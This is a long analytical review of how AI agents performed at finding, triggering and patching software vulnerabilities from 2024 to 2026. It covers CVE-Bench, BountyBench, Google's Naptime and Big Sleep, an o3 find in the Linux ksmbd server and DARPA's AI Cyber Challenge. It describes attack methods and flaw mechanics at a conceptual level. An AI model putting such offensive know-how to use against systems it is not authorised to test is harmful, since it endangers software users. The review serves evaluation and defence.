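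HPTSA cost $24.40 per successful exploit, compared with an estimated $75 for a person who spends an hour and a half exploring the site. The human figure is an assumption, as it was in the earlier study.

### Forty critical flaws, with and without a description

CVE-Bench, released in March 2025, let researchers measure the effect of the description on a larger set of flaws. It contains 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all rated critical and published between May 1 and June 14, 2024. The agent either receives the flaw's description from the National Vulnerability Database or learns only where the application is and what would count as a successful attack. A program automatically checks for eight acceptable outcomes, such as reading a secret table in the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding.

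The paper reports its main results inconsistently. In the abstract and introduction, the best agent exploited up to 13% of the flaws when given descriptions and five attempts. In the results and conclusion, the best scores were 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. By either account, agents built on GPT-4o failed on at least three quarters of the flaws, even when given descriptions.

This is far below the 87% of a year earlier. The flaws were different and the agents could take only 30 steps, whereas the successful WordPress attack in the first study had taken 100. The drop also suggests that the first 15 flaws were an easy selection. HPTSA had a similar drop when tested without descriptions. It had exploited 42% of its original 14 flaws, but a version of it scored at most 13% on CVE-Bench.

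Zhu and colleagues also examined how the successful attacks worked. HPTSA's database specialist could use sqlmap, a long-established program that automatically tests for and exploits SQL injection. In an attack on a billing system, sqlmap located the flaw, but the supervising agent then told the specialist to continue by hand. After 12 failed attempts, the specialist went back to sqlmap and extracted the data. The language model's contribution was to identify SQL injection as a possible flaw and eventually return to sqlmap.

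Another agent, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions than with them. It found easier flaws than the listed ones, often in login forms, which agents tended to attack first. The grader accepts any attack that achieves one of the eight outcomes, so a success on CVE-Bench does not always mean that the agent found or understood the listed critical flaw. The most common reasons for failure included too little exploration and misuse of tools.

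Scores on CVE-Bench have since risen steeply. *CyberEvolver* reports a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score is for version 1.0 of the benchmark. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 fixed problems with its validity, so some of the successes might not count under the corrected versions. Even allowing generously for that, agents in early 2026 could exploit most of the web flaws that had defeated most agents a year earlier, so the weakness of the 2024 agents was not a lasting limit of language models.

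### Four levels of information

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) more carefully separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. It uses 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Unlike an agent on CVE-Bench, the agent gets the source code and its history as well as a running copy of the system.

The researchers gave the agent one of four levels of information about each flaw: nothing, its general category (such as a missing authorisation check), the category and the title of the original bug report, or the whole report. One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. An agent with only the source code has to notice that this check is missing. The report's title nearly reveals the flaw, since it describes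 a bug that allows a user to delete any organisation's project.

With no information, the best of eight agents found and exploited five of the 40 flaws (12.5%) within three attempts. With the full report, the best agent exploited 27 (67.5%). The highest score, 90%, came from an agent that was given a description of the flaw and asked to repair it. These figures are for models from the first half of 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are more reliable evidence of how much the information mattered than of what current agents can do.

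Some of the gap between 12.5% and 67.5% comes from the scoring. An exploit counted as a discovery if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed after the researchers applied one of their patches, or if it caused damage that their general checks could detect, such as deleted data. An agent that found a real flaw outside the researchers' collection could easily receive no credit. The full report also contains the finder's steps for reproducing the flaw, so the exploit task resembles a company employee's job of confirming a report and requires less originality than exploiting a flaw from a two-sentence CVE entry.

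Across the studies, agents in 2024 and 2025 did much better when told what the flaw was. They were adapting known types of attack to a particular site, and they were weak at finding flaws themselves. A patch can reveal more than a description because it shows which lines were wrong. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

### Making up for weak discovery with volume

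An agent that rarely finds a given flaw can still find many flaws if it looks in enough places. BountyBench gives a small example, in which agents given no information found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards, summed across all eight agents. When they were told the category of flaw, the total was $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 categories, and Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent could try them one after another, using more computing in place of the hint. This would take many more runs and presumably produce many more false alarms to check.

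In June 2025, the security start-up XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW said that the system had found the flaws automatically and that staff had reviewed the reports, about a thousand in all, before submitting them. The flaws were in live systems rather than ones prepared as tests, so the result is evidence against the claim that agents succeed only on selected examples. It is weaker evidence of expert depth, because HackerOne's ranking rewards the number of valid reports as well as their severity, and a system that can test many sites at once has an advantage over a person who tests one at a time.

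The web suits this approach unusually well. The same few types of flaw recur across thousands of sites, a test takes seconds, and the site's response usually shows whether the attack worked. A memory flaw in a browser or operating system gives an agent much less information, because most wrong inputs have no visible effect and the faulty line may be among millions of correct ones.

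## Google's Big Sleep and the search for unknown flaws, 2024 to 2025

An agent searching for memory flaws needs to see how close a failed input came to triggering one. In June 2024, Google's Project Zero described Naptime, a system that gave a language model the tools human researchers use for this. The team had been working on it since mid-2023.

Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that includes small, artificial C++ programs with memory flaws. Meta had found that every model scored poorly and concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. In Meta's test, the model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string, without room to reason or the chance to run the program. Glazunov and Brand thought this unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it.

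Naptime lets the model do the same. A code browser shows the source of any named function and every reference to it, so the agent can navigate a large program without reading all of it. A Python tool does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs. A debugger pauses the program at a chosen line and shows the values in memory. Naptime also builds the target with a sanitizer. The agent can report success or give up. If it reports success, a separate controller runs the input to check that the program crashes.

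The team had hoped that a model would consider several theories within one attempt. In practice this was very inefficient, so Naptime starts many independent attempts of up to 16 steps each and keeps any that pass the check.

Glazunov and Brand reported scores up to 20 times as high as Meta's. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, a perfect score, on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption". Both comparisons are between a single attempt in Meta's study and 20 attempts with Naptime. Their fuller results for GPT-4 Turbo separate the effect of the tools from the effect of more attempts. The memory corruption scores come from runs with the sanitizer on.

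| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The tools greatly raised the buffer overflow scores, even on a single attempt. On memory corruption, they barely helped until the agent could try repeatedly, but without them, repeated attempts soon stopped helping. Glazunov and Brand added the last row after noticing that many of the test programs halted on almost any unexpected character, which let a model pass without finding the intended flaw. When they removed that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by more than a quarter.

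Google's researchers described the agent's research as "admittedly rather basic" because each test program, like a CTF challenge, always contained a flaw and took input the same way.

### The first SQLite flaw

Within months, Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and the team tried it on real software. They chose SQLite, a database engine used in many applications, after a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had found a less serious flaw there.

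The Big Sleep team used variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to one that has already been fixed. Google Project Zero gave two reasons. First, attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws, so fuzzing was evidently missing them and searching by hand was worthwhile for attackers. Second, the method suited language models better than an open-ended search, because the agent starts from a definite theory that a similar bug probably exists somewhere. For SQLite, the team applied the idea loosely. They collected recent code changes, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with its commit message, asking it to look for related problems in the current version.

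The flaw it found was in generate_series, an SQLite extension that produces tables of consecutive numbers. SQLite refers to a table's columns by number but uses −1 for the row's own identifier, so any function that treats the number as a position in a list has to handle −1 separately. One function in the extension did not, and a query that mentioned the row identifier made it write just below the start of a small array on the stack. In the build that the agent tested, an assertion (a developer's check) stopped the program before the write. Release builds omit such checks, so the write could corrupt part of a pointer that the program uses moments later. The team judged this likely to be exploitable.

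In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent began with a change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, whose contents the program computes instead of storing. It guessed that nearby code might mishandle the conditions in a query. After reading several functions, it adapted the developers' test for the change and ran it under the debugger. The test failed because it needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent inferred this from the error message, searched the source for virtual tables that were available, and picked generate_series. Its queries then triggered the assertion, in a different function from the one it had suspected.

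Until the crash, the agent's descriptions of what it was trying to trigger were vague. Afterwards it traced the failure to the −1, wrote a one-line query that caused it directly, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send. The flaw was only loosely related to the change that started the search, which the team says is common when people do variant analysis. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

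The team admitted that triggering this flaw from a description would not have been trivial for them. They also thought the model knew more about SQLite than they did, because in some runs it went straight to generate_series without looking for alternatives. The model could not have recalled a flaw that nobody had reported, but its familiarity with a popular open-source program shortened the search. It might do worse on private code that it has never seen.

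### Why fuzzers had missed it

Years of automated testing missed a flaw that a one-line query could trigger, partly because fuzzers had mostly not been run on the affected code. The harness in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, left out the generate_series extension. A second harness contained an older version of the function, without the flaw. A third setup did cover the program that the agent tested, but few people seem to have used it.

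The team ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the same program to test whether a properly aimed fuzzer would have found the flaw. They checked that its starting examples included both necessary keywords, but it still found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Fuzzers like AFL favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, and code coverage was a poor guide here. The team concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

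This is decent evidence that the flaw was not shallow, though 150 CPU-hours is only about six days on one processor core. The team conceded that AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because SQLite rejects most randomly altered text as invalid. They called their results highly experimental and thought that "a target-specific fuzzer would be at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities.

Google Project Zero believed that this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. But it did not say how many code changes the agent had reviewed or how many runs had found nothing or raised a false alarm, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

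### One hundred runs over a kernel file server

In May 2025 Heelan, an independent researcher, published those missing figures for a different search. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how OpenAI's o3 found an unknown flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan worked without an agent. He gave the model code and instructions, and it replied with a written report.

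Heelan had been auditing ksmbd himself and had already found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what fills that memory next may be able to take over the kernel. Heelan used this flaw to test o3. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, covering the handler for one type of request, all the functions it calls to a depth of three, and the setup and closing of connections. A depth of three was the minimum needed to include everything relevant to the flaw. He also explained what ksmbd does, told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, and urged it to report nothing rather than guess.

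In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw eight times. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. (The figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw three times in 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but with so few successes, chance could explain the difference.

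Next Heelan gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but among the other reports he noticed a similar flaw he hadn't known about. When a user logs off, ksmbd releases the memory that describes that user, but the protocol lets a second connection share the same session, and that connection may still be using the memory. To find this flaw, the model had to reason about two simultaneous connections and which objects they share. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding such a flaw.

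The two experiments also show that searching more broadly takes more work. If each run has an 8% chance of finding a flaw, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At 1% per run, reaching the same 95% takes about 300 runs. Somebody then has to read the results, and Heelan put the ratio of correct reports to noise at about one to 50 in the larger search, which still covered only 12,000 lines, a tiny part of the kernel.

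Some of o3's reports suggest more depth than its hit rate does. Heelan had proposed a fix for the flaw he had found himself, but o3's report on the new flaw made him realise that his fix was inadequate, because a second connection could still use the memory in the instant before the program cleared the pointer. When he returned to the first set of results, he found that some of o3's reports had made the same mistake and others had avoided it. In that respect, o3's best reports were better than a specialist's work. But he doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the difference, given the number of false alarms.

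Heelan concluded that o3 could make expert researchers much more productive but was not about to replace them. His account supports both conclusions. He recognised the one good report among dozens of bad ones partly because he knew the code and had already reached an earlier flaw by sharing a session. The run had produced only a written argument, with no crash to confirm it.

### The claim to have foiled an attack

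In July 2025, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, known only to attackers who were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

People already knew this flaw existed when Big Sleep helped to locate it. According to a Google spokesperson in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not immediately tell which flaw it was. The group passed its limited clues to other Google researchers, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

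The clues may have narrowed the search a great deal. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat intelligence group, wrote that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. If the agent also worked from two versions, it may have had to examine little more than the differences between them. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits the agent with a smaller role than Walker did. It lists Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

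Google's executives called the flaw critical, but in that record the company scored it 7.2 out of 10, which is rated high, one band below critical. According to SQLite's maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), an attacker would first need to be able to run database commands of their choice inside an application. The flaw might then let the program read past the end of an array, which could still be useful as one step in an exploit chain.

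Nobody outside Google has been able to confirm the foiled attack. The company would not name the attackers or describe the clues, and SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that it refused to explain how it had stopped them. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marks the flaw as having a proof of concept, a level below active exploitation. That is equally consistent with Google having prevented an attack and with no attack having been close. A fix in SQLite protects people only after the products that contain SQLite adopt it, and Siemens has since listed versions of two of its products as affected.

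### How far the aim has widened

In all these cases, specialists did much of the work of directing the search, and none of the searches produced a working exploit. Judging by Project Zero's work on the Pixel 9, the models helped with a stage that experts already completed quickly, between the slower stages of preparation and exploitation.

In August 2025, Google announced 20 new flaws from a large-scale run of Big Sleep. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names the media software FFmpeg and the image converter ImageMagick among the affected programs. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* adds the Redis database and reports that Big Sleep found and reproduced the flaws without human intervention. Their impact ranged from low to high. Finding flaws in such varied programs is good evidence that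 Big Sleep's first find was not a fluke limited to one familiar program.

By 2026 Google was running successors to Big Sleep across whole products. Its security consultancy, Mandiant, built a separate tool that divides the work among a sequence of agents, several of which vote on whether each suspected flaw is real. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that during an investigation into stolen company code, the tool found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Over ten months it had produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVE entries, with about a dozen more in disclosure. The error rate can't be calculated from those totals, because many findings may concern private code that never receives a CVE number. The tool mostly looks for missing permission checks and common web flaws such as SQL injection.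 Mandiant's consultants also reproduce every confirmed finding by hand, which is especially important because false reports waste maintainers' time.

The Chrome team took the search for flaws in memory-unsafe code further. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the progression from Naptime to Big Sleep, which found flaws in the V8 engine and Chrome's graphics code in 2025, and then to a new Gemini-based system, which searched the wider browser in early 2026. The developers gave the new system Chrome's full history of changes and past vulnerabilities, added a second agent to criticise the first one's findings, and ran it over the same code repeatedly because a model's answers vary from run to run. Big Sleep now helps check new changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026 these automatic checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

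Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. By late July the total for the year had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Google attributes the surge to AI but doesn't say how many of the bugs its own agents found. Outside researchers had also sent it more reports by March than in all of 2025. Google says fuzzing remains especially effective at finding bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the code or on unlikely combinations of operations.

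The best single find from the new system was a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It was a sandbox escape, one of the attack stages that Chrome's reward programme pays most for, and it could trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer. People had read and tested the code during that time, so the find does not look routine. But to use the flaw, an attacker would first have to take control of the confined process that displays web pages, which would require another vulnerability and an exploit for it.

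## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2026

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. Teams had to build a cyber reasoning system, software that finds and repairs flaws in open-source programs with no human help once a round has started. The cost of the systems' searches and how often they failed are on record, whereas Google has published little about either for Big Sleep.

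DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 at the semifinal in August 2024. They also found one real bug in SQLite, which is why Google's team chose SQLite for Big Sleep. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied that final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, so they are not neutral, although much of what they report is unflattering to every team.

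### What the final asked for

The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits. The organisers prepared 53 challenge projects from real C and Java software, such as the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. They scored 48 of these, which contained 63 planted flaws. Thirty-three of the flaws could be anywhere in a program, and the other 30 were in recent code changes that the organisers supplied, at most about 1,400 lines per challenge.

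The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old published ones, so a model could not have memorised the answers. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its system, reports that the competing systems had no general internet access during the rounds, so they could not look up the answers either. The contest therefore avoids Rohlf's objection to the first study of published web flaws.

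Teams could earn points in four ways. A "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program crash or otherwise fail, earned one to two points. A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned three to six. Correctly judging whether an automated bug report was genuine earned up to one. A system could also bundle its findings about the same flaw into a single report, which gained up to seven points if everything matched and lost up to seven if anything didn't. Points for the first three fell as the deadline approached, by up to half. The organisers also reduced a system's score on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong, by 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%.

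The AI Cyber Challenge didn't require systems to write exploits. It asked for a proof of vulnerability, which is another term for a proof of concept, so a system that had crashed the program had no reason to go on to build an exploit primitive, bypass address randomisation or escape a sandbox. The 2025 final used much more realistic software than the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, but it dropped the attacks, which would have tested the depth of the systems' exploit-writing ability.

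The competition also removed some of the preparation for entrants. The organisers took their projects from OSS-Fuzz and supplied 301 harnesses. Choosing an entry point can be a large part of finding a bug, as it was for Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw. Five of the 53 projects had no harness, and the organisers excluded those projects from the scoring.

### Two sets of percentages

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws. On average, they submitted patches in 45 minutes, and a successful task cost about $152.

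There are two sets of success rates because the organisers revised their count of the planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, shown when the agency announced the winners, counted 70 flaws and reported that the systems found 77% and patched 61%. The competition administrator later determined that there had been only 63, which raised the rates for the same results to 86% and 68%. DARPA's corrected announcement describes the 68% in one place as a share of the flaws identified, but it is the share of all 63. The systems found 54 flaws and patched 43, or about 80% of those they found.

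These totals combine the results of seven systems. The winner, Atlantis, submitted 43 correct proofs. Some may have been for real flaws rather than planted ones, so Atlantis alone proved at most 43 of the planted flaws.

In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Axios quotes Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, as calling the final's results "the new floor". The impressive rise between the two rounds can't be attributed to better models alone, because the challenges were different, the teams had another year to work on their systems, and the organisers had replaced a constrained test environment with large budgets that teams managed themselves.

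The real flaws are stronger evidence of discovery because nobody planted them. Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched, while DARPA counts 18, with 11 patched. The study's list gives some idea of how serious they were. Of its ten flaws in C programs, one is a heap overflow, one is a stack overflow, and four are signed integer overflows, where a calculation exceeds the range of its type, an error that is often harmless. The rest are a memory leak, two deliberate aborts and a crash from an invalid memory access. Most of the Java flaws make a program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker could use flaws like these to stop a service, but few of them look like a starting point for taking control of a machine, though confirming that would have required trying to exploit them.

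By DARPA's count, six of the real flaws were in C and 12 were in Java. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Maintainers of the Linux component systemd had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws.

### What $152 leaves out

Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called the average cost of $152 per task "super, super cheap" relative to a person's time, and the agency's announcement compared it with bug bounties of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison with bounties is misleading because a bounty pays for a flaw, while the $152 is the average for any successful proof, patch, report check or bundle, so a system that found one flaw, fixed it and bundled the two had completed three tasks.

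The average also seems to include repeats. DARPA's presentation gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after excluding duplicates, and some of those were wrong. One team's system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw after its main scheduler failed, which could account for much of the difference. The total spending comes to about $610 for each of the 590 submissions, or about $5,000, including the cost of repairs, for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count.

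Even $5,000 covers only computing and model use during the final. It leaves out the teams' two years of engineering, the organisers' work on the challenges and harnesses, and $29.5 million in prizes across the semifinal and final. The cost per flaw would probably be higher in ordinary software, where a search may find nothing. Still, for a company that already has such a system, $5,000 is a modest price for a serious flaw with a tested fix. The contest is good evidence that automated searching had become affordable, but much weaker evidence for a price of $152.

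Models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 spent, or less than a quarter. The rest went on computing, much of it to run the fuzzers the systems were designed to use.

### Three ways to combine models with fuzzers

Six of the seven teams used models to write better seeds, the example inputs a fuzzer starts from. Five also had agents that read the code and wrote a crashing input directly. The three prize-winning teams divided the work between the two methods differently.

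Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined many methods in its system, Atlantis. It ran several kinds of fuzzer, some custom-built, and used models to supply seeds, dictionaries of useful keywords and descriptions of input formats. It also solved for inputs mathematically, as AEG and related systems had done, and ran agents that looked for flaws on their own. These parts all shared their inputs, so one method could continue where another got stuck. For repairs, Atlantis had eight patching agents and stopped when any one produced a patch that passed its tests.

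The security company Trail of Bits built Buttercup to break each challenge into a fixed series of small steps. Its engineers used language models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a well-divided problem didn't need them. Models wrote seeds for code that the fuzzer hadn't reached and tried to write inputs that would crash the program. To repair a bug, one agent diagnosed the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch and a fourth analysed failures.

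RoboDuck, by the company Theori, gave models the most control. Models and a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) listed suspected bugs, and RoboDuck filtered the list partly by a model's confidence in each one. One agent then looked for an input that would reach the suspect line, and another adjusted the input until it triggered the flaw. Theori's developers called this second stage "exploit", but its goal was only to crash the program. Fuzzers ran alongside the agents and exchanged inputs with them.

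The table gives the results for all seven teams, with the numbers of correct submissions calculated from the study's accuracy rates. Duplicates are excluded.

| Team | Score | Computing | Models | Correct proofs | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 |
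| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

Good fuzzing could evidently still match or beat a model-led search for crashes in 2025. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing and program analysis, used models for supporting jobs such as writing seeds, and spent only $1,100 on them. It produced almost as many correct proofs as the winner. Fuzzing Brain's mostly model-driven system produced 28. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025), the team's own account, reports that six of those 28 were previously unknown flaws.

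Models seem to have mattered more in Java, where RoboDuck earned the most points for proofs. RoboDuck cost about $151 per point, less than the $181 that Trail of Bits advertises for Buttercup.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Buttercup and RoboDuck kept up at first but stopped gaining points about halfway through. The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge with 47 harnesses, each taking up nearly 21 gigabytes when compiled. Together they needed about a terabyte, enough to fill a system's disk if it didn't delete them. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code, and Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly. Atlantis silently failed on every Java challenge from one project, but it continued to score in all seven phases of the contest.

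Theori also lost second place because many of its patches were wrong. It had 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220 before penalties, but a deduction of about 16 points put it third.

Proofs contributed only 80 of Team Atlanta's 393 points, while patches contributed 171 and correct bundles 136. The ranking therefore mostly reflects which system could repair flaws, submit correct bundles and stay running for six days. Those abilities are important in a product for companies, but they have little to do with whether a model can find a flaw that a specialist would miss.

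### Comparison with plain tools

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tried simple tools on the planted flaws to learn how hard they were to find. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 in three runs of up to six hours per harness. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The test favoured the fuzzer because the researchers aimed it at harnesses known to lead to a flaw, whereas the contest systems had to search all of them. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching.

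To test repairs, Zhang and colleagues gave each flaw's crashing input to two agents. A minimal patching agent fixed 31 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, fixed 33. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied these basic methods would have finished in the top three.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in the challenges that supplied the recent code changes. Two teams had fuzzers that could target the changed code, but neither found anything there that teams without them had missed, so the study attributes the 15 finds to the models' reasoning. Models were also good at meeting conditions that randomly altered inputs almost never meet. Some flaws needed a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form, and others lay behind compression, URL encoding or a pattern check on the input. The agents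 could read the checking code and write an input that passed.

This is the contest's clearest evidence of expert depth. Triggering a flaw is a stage of exploit development, and models did it where the standard automated tool could not. But in most of these successes, the models had a short list of places to look.

Nine of the planted flaws were not found by any contestant. Judging by the study's figures, plain fuzzing could find two of them. Some of the misses had trivial causes, such as using the wrong sanitizer or testing an input only once when the crash came on the second try. The flaws that neither the systems nor the fuzzer found exposed more basic limits. Two in curl required an input that would still be correct after several encryption or encoding steps, and the models' small errors accumulated across those steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a tool check each step. Others,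 in PDFBox, made the program hang or use up its memory. Once a fuzzer had found an easy hang, it kept triggering that one and never reached the deeper ones. Because all hangs looked much the same, the systems also tended to discard new ones as duplicates.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

DARPA valued repair above discovery, and the contest produced better evidence on repair than any of the earlier studies. Many of the patches were small, and four teams generated patches of a single line. Buttercup submitted the largest patch, at over 300 lines, which Trail of Bits (2025) considers a sign that Buttercup understood complex code.

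Automated tests missed many errors in such patches. In the later experiment, 53 of Claude Code's patches compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests, but two experts read them and rejected 20. Some only hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. One for an image library gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours, and another introduced a memory leak. The minimal agent did slightly worse, with 26 of 57 rejected. The two best contest systems had lower error rates, with 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's judged incorrect. Teams with high accuracy tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program or use a model to criticise the fix.

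The 45-minute average also excludes the time a maintainer needs to check whether a patch is one of the bad ones. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, and a person took a week to review them.

The systems were not very good at assessing other people's bug reports either. The organisers sent out 13 reports, of which eight were genuine. 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine, while a system that answered "genuine" every time would have got eight right.

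### After the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, by the time the programme ended in March 2026. DARPA awarded $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. That is far more than $152, but the awards also paid for dealing with maintainers and getting flaws fixed.

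The 83 flaws show that the systems could find more than what organisers had planted. They are weaker evidence of autonomy, because the teams chose the targets and had to rework their systems first. The contest versions produced data for a scoring program, so the teams had to make them write reports that maintainers could read and accept a wider range of inputs than the contest's standard format. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, whose software usually comes without source code, and its engineers say models still have trouble reading compiled code.

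Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not see how the tools would work in their environment, others trusted their own staff, and some were interested but could not get permission. Many also run customised equipment that makes patches hard to test, so getting patches faster does not by itself make them safer.

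Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can now complete in hours security assessments that used to take several people six months. He sells such a service, and the publication gives no comparison to support the figure. He was unimpressed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, saying of AI bug-hunting that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". The contest and the 83 later discoveries are good evidence for that claim about finding flaws, but not about writing exploits. The final did not require exploits and, as far as the published results show, neither did the follow-on programme.

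## From finding flaws to exploiting them, January to April 2026

At the start of 2026, language models were much better at crashing programs than at taking control of them. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the easier skill on 1,507 memory flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already found all of them. In the main version of the test, an agent gets the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, including its rough location and cause. It must then write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if a sanitizer stops the unpatched program but not the patched one.

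Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws and GPT-5, with extended reasoning, 22.0%. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores may not be able to rise much further. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It also cites Anthropic's finding that leading models crash the program in over 95% of the tasks if any crash counts. Many of the remaining failures are therefore probably crashes from the wrong flaw.

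CyberGym tests agents only up to the point of triggering a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends it to discovery and repair, with 920 flaws, but not to exploitation.

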